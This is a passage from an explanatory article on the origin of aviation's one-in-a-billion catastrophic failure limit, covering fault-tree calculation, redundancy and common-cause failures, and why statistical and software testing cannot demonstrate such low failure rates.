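Passengers would face the same overall risk, but under equal shares the manufacturer must spend money on the ten hard conditions and gets no credit for doing better than necessary on the ninety easy ones.

Equal shares are practical because an equipment supplier can know its limit before anyone has designed the rest of the aircraft, and the limit is the same on the next aircraft. To set unequal shares, a regulator would have to know early in the design which conditions were hard to control, and the teams responsible for different systems would compete for the larger allowances. The drawback of equal shares is that a condition that would kill two people gets the same limit as one that would kill five hundred, because both are classed as catastrophic.

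### How much the result depends on the inputs

Each input multiplies or divides the result, so an error in any of them throws the result off by the same factor. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Accidents per flight hour | Share caused by systems | Total for all systems | Number of conditions | Limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The JAA's inputs | 10^-6 | 10% | 10^-7 | 100 | 10^-9 |
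| Vincent's rate for the 1970s, no improvement required | 4 × 10^-6 | 10% | 4 × 10^-7 | 100 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| A tenfold lower accident rate, roughly today's | 10^-7 | 10% | 10^-8 | 100 | 10^-10 |
| Systems cause a twentieth of accidents | 10^-6 | 5% | 5 × 10^-8 | 100 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| Ten conditions | 10^-6 | 10% | 10^-7 | 10 | 10^-8 |
| One thousand conditions | 10^-6 | 10% | 10^-7 | 1,000 | 10^-10 |

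The last row gives the limit regulators would have to set if an airliner had a thousand catastrophic conditions. If they kept the limit at 10^-9 and all thousand conditions reached it, the total would be 10^-6 per flight hour. Systems alone would cause as many serious accidents as the JAA attributed to all causes combined. Even with one hundred conditions, the total would be 3 × 10^-7 if each one reached three times the limit, which the FAA tolerates.

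Different defensible inputs can therefore raise or lower the answer by a factor of ten. Most of that spread comes from the number of conditions, which nobody has published, and the decade chosen for the accident rate.

### Why the FAA left the values unchanged

If regulators repeated the calculation with today's accident rate, they would get a limit of about 10^-10, but the FAA has not done so. In its 2024 circular, the FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals and that it is keeping them because experience in service has shown that the level of safety achieved "continues to be acceptable". It credits that safety to fail-safe design and to the combination of qualitative and quantitative guidance, rather than to the numbers alone.

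The British regulators derived the limit from an accident rate, whereas the FAA now justifies it by the safety of the aircraft designed under it. On this view, the limit is part of a method that has worked as a whole, so it no longer matters much whether there were ever one hundred conditions, or whether one accident per million hours was right for the 1960s.

The current accident rate gives the FAA some support. If every jet flying in 2025 had one hundred catastrophic conditions exactly at the limit, system failures alone would have caused about eight catastrophes over the 78.3 million flight hours Boeing counted. Boeing lists three fatal accidents from all causes, or four with the Air India crash. So airliners are much safer than the derivation requires. The comparison also makes it doubtful that the limit itself keeps them safe, since aircraft that only just met it would crash more often.

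Another argument for leaving the number alone, which the FAA does not make, is that the baseline covers accidents from every cause, and much of the improvement has had little to do with system reliability. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water fell by 94 per cent over twenty years, helped by better navigation displays and terrain warnings. A limit tied to the overall accident rate would have become stricter for hydraulics and electrical power because crews were making this kind of error less often.

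However, "acceptable" is a judgement, and the FAA does not state what accident rate would change its mind. Unlike a derived limit, which changes when its inputs change, a limit justified by satisfactory experience can stay the same until something goes wrong.

### The same figure from the life of a fleet

Regulators can also reach the number from the fleet-life definition of "extremely improbable". According to MathPages, the 2002 "Arsenal" draft expressed the original intent in this way: over 10 million flight hours, the chance that a particular system failure causes a catastrophe should be below 1 in 100. The limit follows directly:

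10^-9 per flight hour × 10^7 flight hours = 0.01

This is largely the same calculation in another form, so it adds little independent support for the figure. A total of 10^-7 per flight hour means one accident in 10 million hours, and dividing that accident equally among a hundred conditions gives each a hundredth. The 1 in 100 therefore depends on the same arbitrary assumption as the original derivation.

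The fleet version does make the consequences easier to see. If one hundred failure conditions are each at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over 10 million flight hours is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

The size of the fleet matters just as much. Ten million hours is the lifetime flying of 200 aircraft at 50,000 hours each. If a type flew ten times as much, each condition at the limit would have about a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would produce ten catastrophes on average. To keep the chance for each condition at 1 per cent, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 10^-10. The regulator does not do this, so for a popular aircraft the verbal definition is harder to satisfy than the numerical limit.

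When a hazard arises only in part of a flight, its average risk per flight hour depends on how long the flight is. MathPages gives the example of a system that can fail catastrophically only in the first 30 minutes, at a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour. The risk is 10^-8 per flight. On an aircraft whose flights average ten hours, that is 10^-9 per flight hour, which just meets the limit. On an aircraft whose flights average two hours, the same system has a risk of 5 × 10^-9 per flight hour, five times the limit, because the aircraft takes off five times as often for the same number of hours.

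MathPages regards this as correct, since the aim is to limit accidents over 10 million hours of flying. The FAA's 2024 circular forbids manufacturers from averaging the risk over the length of the flight when a condition can occur only in certain phases. They must instead divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual duration. The system in the example would then be rated at 10^-8 per hour and miss the target on both aircraft. The FAA's method gives passengers on long flights more protection, but it loses the link to a fixed number of accidents per flight hour, on which the derivation depends.

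### Small aeroplanes, air taxis and air traffic control

The FAA has used the same argument for small aeroplanes with different inputs. For light single-engine aircraft, its circular AC 23.1309-1E (2011) starts from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. It again attributes 10 per cent to systems, but assumes ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of one hundred:

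10^-4 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10^-6 per flight hour

The limit for light aircraft is a thousand times looser than for airliners. A factor of one hundred comes from their worse accident record, and a factor of ten from assuming ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of one hundred. Light aircraft have simpler systems, so fewer conditions are plausible, but neither number came from a count. The FAA tightens the limit in steps for larger aircraft, down to 10^-9 for commuter aeroplanes. Each category's target is based on its own accident record, so people in light aircraft get less protection because light aircraft have always been more dangerous.

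Electric air taxis, which take off and land vertically, have no accident record from which to derive a target. Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned to apply the same limits as for airliners, 10^-9 for catastrophic failures and 10^-3 for minor ones, in its "Category Enhanced", which covers aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. He derives 10^-9 from the history of large aeroplanes and offers no separate derivation for the new aircraft. One could still defend the number as a promise to passengers that an air taxi will meet the airliner standard, but that standard may not mean the same thing for an air taxi. An air taxi making 15-minute trips would take off and land four times per flight hour, and a small electric aircraft might have far fewer than one hundred catastrophic conditions, or different ones.

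Air traffic control in Europe had a target of 1.55 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour, which looks much more exact than 10^-9. John Spriggs, an engineer at the British air traffic company NATS, recalled its origin in a mailing-list message reproduced by Redmill (2017), in *A different Historical Question*. Someone selected a set of accidents by criteria such as Western-built commercial aircraft in controlled airspace, and worked out a rate per flight. Someone acting for the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body, then applied an improvement factor and cut the result to two decimal places, which gave 2.31 × 10^-8 per flight. By convention, an average flight lasted 90 minutes:

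2.31 × 10^-8 ÷ 1.5 hours = 1.54 × 10^-8 per flight hour

They rounded this up to 1.55. Unlike the JAA, they required an improvement. Spriggs mentions no division among failure conditions. He had lost his references, so this account is one engineer's recollection.

Spriggs was writing because people had since come to treat the numbers as authoritative in their own right. Someone writing a standard in another field had taken both targets as exact, divided one by the other, and concluded that the average flight lasts 89.4 minutes.

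## How manufacturers calculate a probability of one in a billion

To check a new aircraft against the 10^-9 limit, a manufacturer needs the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never happened on it and, if the design is good, never will. Engineers cannot measure that probability, so they calculate it from failures they have records of, such as generators stopping and relays sticking. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to show that the failures are independent and that the engineers have thought of all of them.

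### From functions to fault trees

Engineers start with the aircraft's functions rather than its parts. In a functional hazard assessment, they work out what would happen if each function, such as supplying electrical power or slowing the aircraft on the runway, stopped or went wrong. They list the resulting failure conditions and assign each a severity class. The FAA advises manufacturers to do this early, because the class affects how much redundancy the system needs. It also asks them to consider failure conditions in combination, because several that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

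Once a design exists, engineers use two methods to analyse how it could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up to the whole aircraft. In a fault tree analysis, they start with a failure condition and work back to its causes. The usual guide to both methods is ARP 4761, which the engineering society SAE first published in 1996.

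At each level of the fault tree, engineers ask what could cause the event above. They join the causes with an "or" gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" gate if they must happen together. They stop when they reach events with known failure rates. They then extract the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would produce the failure condition. If an aircraft's only power sources are two generators and a battery, the failure of all three is a minimal cut set for the loss of all power.

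Each event in a cut set then needs a probability:

probability of failure ≈ failure rate × exposure time

Exposure time is the period between when a part was last known to work and when it will next be known to work. This is usually one flight if the crew would notice the failure, or the interval between checks if the part can fail unnoticed. The FAA asks for failure rates from the part of a component's life when the rate is steady, after early defects have shown up and before the component wears out. If the failure rate changes with age, engineers may have to set a replacement time.

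Engineers multiply the probabilities of the events within each cut set, then add the results. The sum slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, people accept this because the exact formula for 30 cut sets has more than a billion terms, and overstating the risk is safer than understating it.

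The Goodrich electrical analysis that Bond reproduces gives an idea of the results:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Calculated probability | Limit ÷ calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one alternating-current bus | 10^-3 | 2.75 × 10^-4 | 3.6 |
| Loss of two alternating-current buses | 10^-5 | 2.28 × 10^-7 | 44 |
| Loss of two control and display units | 10^-7 | 4.72 × 10^-9 | 21 |
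| Loss of all four direct-current buses and both batteries | 10^-9 | 5.34 × 10^-11 | 19 |

The last figure equals one loss in about 19 billion flight hours. It has three significant digits, but the method is not that precise, which is why the FAA tolerates results up to three times the limit.

### The average probability per flight hour

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers treat an aircraft's life as a series of N flights, all of average duration T. They work out the probability of the condition on each flight, P1 to PN, and calculate:

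average probability per flight hour = (P1 + P2 + ... + PN) ÷ N ÷ T

Manufacturers average over flights because some flights are riskier than others. For example, a hidden failure is more likely to be present just before a check than just after one. Dividing by T makes the figures for short-haul and long-haul aircraft comparable.

Because of this division, the same take-off risk is rated five times higher for two-hour flights than for ten-hour flights, unless engineers follow the FAA's 2024 circular and divide it by one hour. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* objects that the one-hour rule departs from the formula European regulators use, and that the FAA kept it without properly answering criticism from the public consultation.

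The article's more serious complaint is that the FAA garbled the averaging step after the consultation closed. For hidden failures, the published formula divides a single probability by N without specifying which flight the probability belongs to. The author suspects that the FAA wanted to count how often a hidden failure arises, not how many flights it is present on. Suppose a hidden failure that leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If they find it after 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000, and the risk is a thousand times greater, although the failure arises seven times in both cases.

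The author, who says he helped write the recent update of ARP 4761, concludes that nobody can use the formula as printed. The formula would make sense if it referred to the last flight before a check, but it would then give the rate at which the failure arises, which is the wrong measure of danger. The practical harm is probably limited, since manufacturers can propose the older formula instead.

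### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose a function has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. On a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is:

10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8

This is ten times the limit. With a third channel of the same quality, the probability falls to 10^-12, a thousandth of the limit. Redundancy is attractive because it lets engineers build a system with very high calculated reliability from ordinary parts.

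Redundancy works less well on long flights, because a channel that fails early leaves the aircraft with less redundancy for the remaining hours. Over ten hours, each channel has about a 10^-3 probability of failing. The probability of losing two channels is 10^-6 per flight, or 10^-7 per flight hour, which is ten times the hourly probability on the one-hour flight.

All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Now suppose that 1 per cent of channel failures have a common cause, such as a leak, an overheated equipment bay or a shared manufacturing defect, and that this cause disables every channel at once. One per cent of 10^-4 is 10^-6 per hour, and that figure dominates the total:

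| Number of channels | All failures independent | 1% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10^-8 | About 10^-6 |
| Three | 10^-12 | About 10^-6 |
| Four | 10^-16 | About 10^-6 |

The system's probability of failure is now a thousand times the limit, and adding channels does not lower it. To bring a three-channel system within the limit, engineers would have to reduce the share of channel failures that have a common cause to one in 100,000. They could hardly confirm that share from records, because a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours takes a billion hours to fail 100,000 times.

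Channels can also depend on each other through the load they share. Bond describes the electrical system of a four-engined maritime patrol aircraft. In a simplified calculation that ignores exposure time, each generator had a failure probability of 10^-5, so the probability of losing all four was 10^-20. As an hourly rate, this would mean one loss in nearly a million times the age of the universe. With two engines shut down, the probability of losing both remaining generators was still only 10^-10 for one pair. The other pair was more likely to fail when running alone, at 10^-4 per generator, so the probability of losing both was 10^-8, ten times the 10^-9 limit. By the time anyone challenged the generator manufacturer's assumptions, the design was too far advanced for significant changes.

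Failure records cannot establish that systems fail independently, so engineers look for shared weaknesses in the design. The FAA describes three ways to do this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft to see whether one system's failure could damage its neighbours, or whether an installer could route cables badly. In a particular risk analysis, they consider events from outside the systems, such as fire, leaking fluid, a bird strike or a burst tyre. In a common mode analysis, they look for errors in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance that could affect several channels in the same way.

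These studies are the main response to the criticism that engineers simply assume independence. Under the fail-safe rule, the FAA also treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If engineers found the 1 per cent common cause in the example, they would normally have to design it out, however rare it was. If they missed it, the calculation would omit it and still give 10^-12.

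How often engineers miss such causes depends on how well they do the studies. Bond points out that zonal analysis requires a nearly final layout, and by then changes are slow and expensive. He reported in 2006 that analysts frequently ignored damage from external sources, often because they thought it was too difficult or time-consuming to assess.

### Hidden failures and the interval between checks

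A backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection, so its probability depends on how often someone checks it. Suppose a catastrophic failure condition needs two failures, one of an active part and one of a hidden part, and each part fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If mechanics check the hidden part every T hours, the probability that it has failed rises from zero just after a check to 10^-5 × T just before the next. The average is half of that, which gives:

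10^-5 × (10^-5 × T ÷ 2) = 10^-9 per flight hour, so T = 20 hours

An airliner that flies ten hours a day would need a check every two days. With a check every 1,000 hours, the probability would be 5 × 10^-8, fifty times the limit. The FAA uses the probability at the end of the interval instead of the average, which is more cautious and would shorten the required interval from twenty hours to ten.

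Such frequent manual checks are impractical, so designers add monitors that alert the crew or self-tests that run when the system powers up. The FAA prefers these to scheduled inspections. If the calculation depends on an inspection, the manufacturer may have to make it a certification maintenance requirement, which is a task every operator must carry out. The calculated probability is then valid only as long as operators do so.

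The average risk can be acceptable even when the danger is concentrated in a small number of flights, a concern MathPages calls "specific risk." In the example, whenever the hidden part has failed, the aircraft flies with a catastrophic risk of 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the limit.

For catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of them hidden, the FAA's 2024 rule sets two limits. The probability of the hidden failure must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once that failure is present, the remaining failures that could cause the catastrophe must be remote, on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less. Manufacturers must also show that adding a monitor or more redundancy would be impractical.

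The FAA illustrates the limits with a fault tree for an aircraft whose flights average 2.5 hours. Seven cut sets can cause the catastrophe:

| Cut set | Probability of active failure(s) | Probability of hidden failure(s) | Product, per flight | Under the extra limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | Fails: hidden failure too likely |
| 2 | 5 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-10 | Fails: active failure too likely |
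| 3 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 10^-5, same part as in 2 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Fails when combined with 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 10^-5, a different part | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 × 10^-5 and 2.5 × 10^-6 | None | 1.3 × 10^-10 | Exempt: nothing hidden |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Passes |
| 7 | 5 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^-3 and 5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Exempt: needs three failures |

The products add up to 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, just inside the 10^-9 limit. The total would have looked satisfactory under the older guidance, but three of the seven cut sets break the new limits. In the first, the hidden part fails at 4 × 10^-6 per hour and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. In the second and third, the same hidden failure leaves the aircraft vulnerable to two different active failures, whose combined rate is 3 × 10^-5 per flight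 hour.

### Where the failure rates come from

The calculation also needs accurate failure rates. For many years, engineers took the rates for electronic parts from an American military handbook, Mil-Hdbk-217. Bond reports a 1987 US Army survey that tested predictions made with the handbook on radios of a common design from nine manufacturers. The specification required an average of 1,250 hours between failures. Eight of the nine manufacturers predicted that their radios would meet it, but only two manufacturers' radios did in the field. The worst prediction was 5,765 hours, for radios that averaged 74. One manufacturer underestimated its radios, predicting 1,600 hours when they averaged 3,612.

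The median radio failed between five and six times as often as predicted. Rough handling probably accounts for some of the gap, as Bond notes, and results for army radios may not apply to airliner parts. But if both parts in a two-failure cut set failed that much more often than expected, the true probability would be about thirty times the calculated one, because the two errors multiply. That is far more than the factor of three the FAA tolerates. The handbook was last revised in 1995, but Bond found in 2006 that engineers still used it frequently.

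Estimates of outside conditions can vary even more. The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For a flight on which the crew needs a stall warning, it lists both 10^-2, from in-service observation, and 4 × 10^-6, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Suppose the warning system has failed on one flight in 100,000. The probability that the crew needs a warning and doesn't get one is then 10^-7 or 4 × 10^-11 per flight. An engineer who chose the second value could report a probability 2,500 times lower for the same equipment.

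Analysts with this much freedom can be tempted to work backwards from the target. Bond, who had worked for an equipment supplier, describes commercial departments adjusting reliability estimates to win contracts, and designers analysing their own work without an independent check. In his account, certification reviewers mostly trusted the analyst, questioned only rates that looked unusually optimistic, and assumed that the fault tree included every relevant event. He also mentions a widely used fault-tree program that gave wrong probabilities because of a programming error. Bond was arguing for his own new system to track failures in service, so he had reason to emphasise the faults of the existing one. But Concorde's engineers had worried about similar pressures when they warned against becoming "probability happy".

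The FAA requires manufacturers to justify their data and assumptions. If they cannot validate an important input, they must build in extra margin or show that the conclusion would hold even if the input were wrong. This requirement is sensible for a failure rate that might be off by a factor of five, but it offers less protection against an event that nobody has included in the analysis.

### Hazards missing from the tree

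Leaving a cause out of a fault tree in effect sets its probability to zero. The FAA acknowledges part of this problem, observing that engineers who work upwards from components typically identify only the dominant ways each can fail. Its example of a more obscure failure is an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. The FAA does not consider it practical to examine every component of a modern microcircuit. Engineers can instead analyse whole functions, and compensate by assuming that every failure of the circuit leads to the condition they are worried about.

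Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more fundamental objection. In a section of her book *Engineering a Safer World* titled "Confusing Safety with Reliability", she argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. For example, an aircraft might be able to brake on landing only when sensors detect weight on both main wheels. If it touches down on one wheel in a crosswind, the sensors, computer and brakes all work correctly, but the aircraft does not slow down. An engineer building a fault tree from component failures has no failure rate to enter for this, because no component has failed. A presentation from AVIATE (2024) at the University of Illinois makes the same criticism of probabilistic risk assessment, and also objects that the method requires failures to be independent.

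Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argue that automation has made such problems harder to spot, because engineers struggle to foresee every harmful interaction and every flaw in the requirements. They compare the standard process with Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA treat safety as a problem of control and ask when giving, withholding or mistiming a command would be dangerous.

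Leveson and colleagues had already tested STPA on the wheel-brake system that ARP 4761 uses as its worked example. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes their conclusion that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Another engineer pointed out in the discussion that the comparison involved only this one example. Ladkin (2014) replied that reworking an example was a standard way to compare methods, but he was wary of generalising from it. He still agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional methods.

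The wheel-brake comparison is reasonable evidence that a competent analysis can miss hazards. It is weaker evidence about how many missed hazards remain in a real airliner, because a manufacturer has far more people and time than someone writing a textbook example, and also runs simulator and flight tests. STPA does not supply a better number, because it identifies unsafe commands and the design constraints that would prevent them, without giving probabilities. Regulators have examined STPA in a joint study, reported by the FAA, that included experts from EASA, NASA and the Brazilian regulator.

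The standard process addresses design errors separately from the probability calculation. For complex systems, the FAA relies on development assurance, which consists of planned reviews, tests and other checks intended to find mistakes in requirements and design. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous these checks must be. Passing them does not change the probability at the top of the fault tree, because that probability is calculated only from the events in the tree.

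Hazards and common causes that the calculation overlooks can only make the true risk higher than the calculated one. A calculated probability well above 10^-9 is therefore a good reason to change a design, unless the assumed failure rates are too pessimistic, but a probability well below 10^-9 is much weaker evidence that the design is safe. The FAA likewise holds that a calculation alone is generally not enough.

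## Why testing cannot demonstrate the figure

A manufacturer that doubted its fault trees could in principle run the finished system and count how often the catastrophic failure condition occurred. But it would have to run the system for about three billion hours to show that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours.

### How long the test would last

Suppose the failure condition occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it does not occur in T hours of testing is:

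e^(-λT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a clean run lets engineers rule out high rates. They choose a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, and look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(-λT) equal to 1 - C gives:

upper bound on λ = -ln(1 - C) ÷ T

At 95 per cent confidence, -ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3 divided by the hours of testing. To bring it down to 10^-9, engineers need:

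T = 3 ÷ 10^-9 = 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours

One unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years. A thousand units would take 342 years.

A single failure during the test makes it longer. The engineers must then find the rate at which one failure or none would have had only a 5 per cent chance, and the requirement rises from 3 billion hours to 4.74 billion. Accepting less confidence shortens the test, but not to anything practical:

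| Confidence that the rate is below 10^-9 | Years for one unit, no failures | Years for one unit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79,000 | 192,000 |
| 90% | 263,000 | 444,000 |
| 95% | 342,000 | 542,000 |
| 99% | 526,000 | 758,000 |

The last column assumes that the engineers leave the design unchanged after the failure, which they would be unlikely to do after a catastrophe. Repairing the fault creates a new design, and they can count the earlier hours towards it only if they are sure that the repair introduced no new fault.

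Even a system that just meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour, has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in a test of three billion hours. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower.

Flight tests are far shorter than the three billion failure-free hours needed. The CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, a British rule with the same minimum hours as its American counterpart, requires at least 300 hours of reliability flying if the aircraft has a turbine engine of a new type, and 150 hours otherwise. After 300 hours without the failure condition, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 1 in 100 per hour, ten million times the limit. After 5,000 such hours, it would be 6 in 10,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest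 that flight tests might provide 1,000 flights before certification, whereas all the aircraft of a type might make 100 million to a billion flights in service. Even the 1,969 million hours that Boeing counts for large Western-built jets since 1959 are fewer than three billion.

### Repairing software until it is reliable

Computer scientists disagreed as early as 1968 about whether testing could establish that software was reliable. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, quotes two opposing views from a NATO conference that year. Llewelyn and Wickens wanted buyers to be able to run enough experiments on a program to reach the level of confidence they required. Edsger Dijkstra was convinced that nobody could establish a program's quality after it was written, because its quality depended on how it was designed.

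Two papers published in 1993 showed that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's target. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, begins by explaining how software can have a failure rate at all. A program does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start, but a fault causes a failure only when a particular input or sequence of inputs arrives. Because the inputs from the aircraft vary, the failures look random from outside.

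Butler and Finelli used a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, and with ten thousand copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

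Stopping at the first failure would also make the test unreliable. If engineers set the pass mark so that a good system had only a 5 per cent chance of rejection, a system ten times worse than the target would pass more than half the time. To cut the bad system's chance of passing to about 1 per cent, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with ten thousand copies.

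In practice, engineers test software by running it until it fails, correcting the fault and running it again. The time between failures usually grows as they do this, and statisticians have built reliability growth models that extrapolate from the trend. In theory, such a model could predict an extremely low failure rate without the testing time needed to measure it directly.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the trend they fitted, each repair cut the failure probability by a factor of about four. To meet their target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 3 in 10^15 of them. On the trend, the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair a fault only after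 they have found it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Even these figures assume that the trend continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

The second paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), explains why testing yields less and less. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. Once engineers have removed them, the remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In the paper's data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. That improvement of less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing.

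They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation, a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour. If such an error were catastrophic, one such fault would produce failures at 20 times the aviation limit.

### Even odds after a clean run

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a test without failures should change someone's belief about the failure rate. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief, called a prior, and revises it after the test.

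They first considered an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, this observer gives each rate a weight of e^(-λT), the probability that a system with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the weighted rates gives a simple result:

probability of no failure in the next t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

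When t equals T, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect only even odds of another 1,000. The chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion without a failure.

A Bayesian calculation requires as much testing as a conventional one. For the same observer to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour, the system must run for three billion hours without a failure.

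The formula assumes more ignorance than anyone has about a new airliner. After 300 hours of flight testing without the failure, it gives a fleet about six chances in a million of flying 50 million hours without it, and no regulator would believe that. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior is unrealistic, then consider an observer who has reasons for confidence before the test begins.

In their example, the observer wants to conclude that a system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. One prior that leads to this conclusion after a test without failures already gives the system a 46 per cent chance before the test. Another starts at 49.9 per cent, so the test adds almost nothing. The aviation target is a thousand times stricter than the one in this example.

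A short test can still show whether a system is likely to be very unreliable. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system fails at a rate of 10^-9 per hour and a 10 per cent chance that a serious mistake has raised the rate to 1 in 100 per hour. The bad system would have only a 5 per cent chance of running for 300 hours without failure, so a clean run would raise the regulator's confidence in the good one from 90 to more than 99 per cent. But a system that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would pass the same test 99.7 per cent of the time. The test therefore barely distinguishes 10^-5 from 10^-9, and confidence in the lower figure has to come from other evidence.

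### Faster tests and simulators

If a program receives inputs only occasionally, engineers can test it faster by feeding them in one after another. Butler and Finelli calculated how long their ten-hour target would take to test at a tenth of a second per input. The test would take 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second in service, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, 16 months for one that receives an input every day, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month.

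Accelerated testing can work for a system that rarely has to act and reaches each decision quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Flight controls are a bad candidate for accelerated testing because they process at least ten inputs a second, and designers tend to use all the computer's speed. Checking each answer can also take longer than producing it.

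Engineers can speed up some hardware tests by applying more heat, vibration or load than the part will meet in service, provided they know how the extra stress affects the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this usually doesn't work for software, because software fails on specific combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high.

Simulation has improved much more than the 1993 papers anticipated. A thousand computers, each running the simulation 342 times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in a year. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap, fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argued that the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is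 correct.

Those doubts limit what even an endless simulation can show. If engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something dangerous, a clean run of any length cannot make them more than 99 per cent confident in the aircraft. At a target of 10^-9 per flight hour, the omitted events may be the ones that matter. A simulator would not have reproduced the galley leak that reached several generator control units on a Boeing 747 in 2008 unless someone had thought to model the drains.

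### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can measure the failure rates of ordinary parts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a part fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which they can get by running 300 parts for six weeks. They can then combine the measured rates in a fault tree.

The method replaces an impossible measurement with several feasible ones only if the parts fail independently. If two channels can fail together, their joint failure rate counts towards the total, so it must also be below 10^-9 per hour, and measuring it directly would take another three billion hours. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA add that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if the model has few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways.

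The software equivalent of redundant hardware is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli considered three versions, each of which fails once in a million executions. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

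A test long enough to measure each version's failure rate is far too short to show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^-7, engineers who ran the system for a century would most likely never see two versions fail together. If they concluded from this that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

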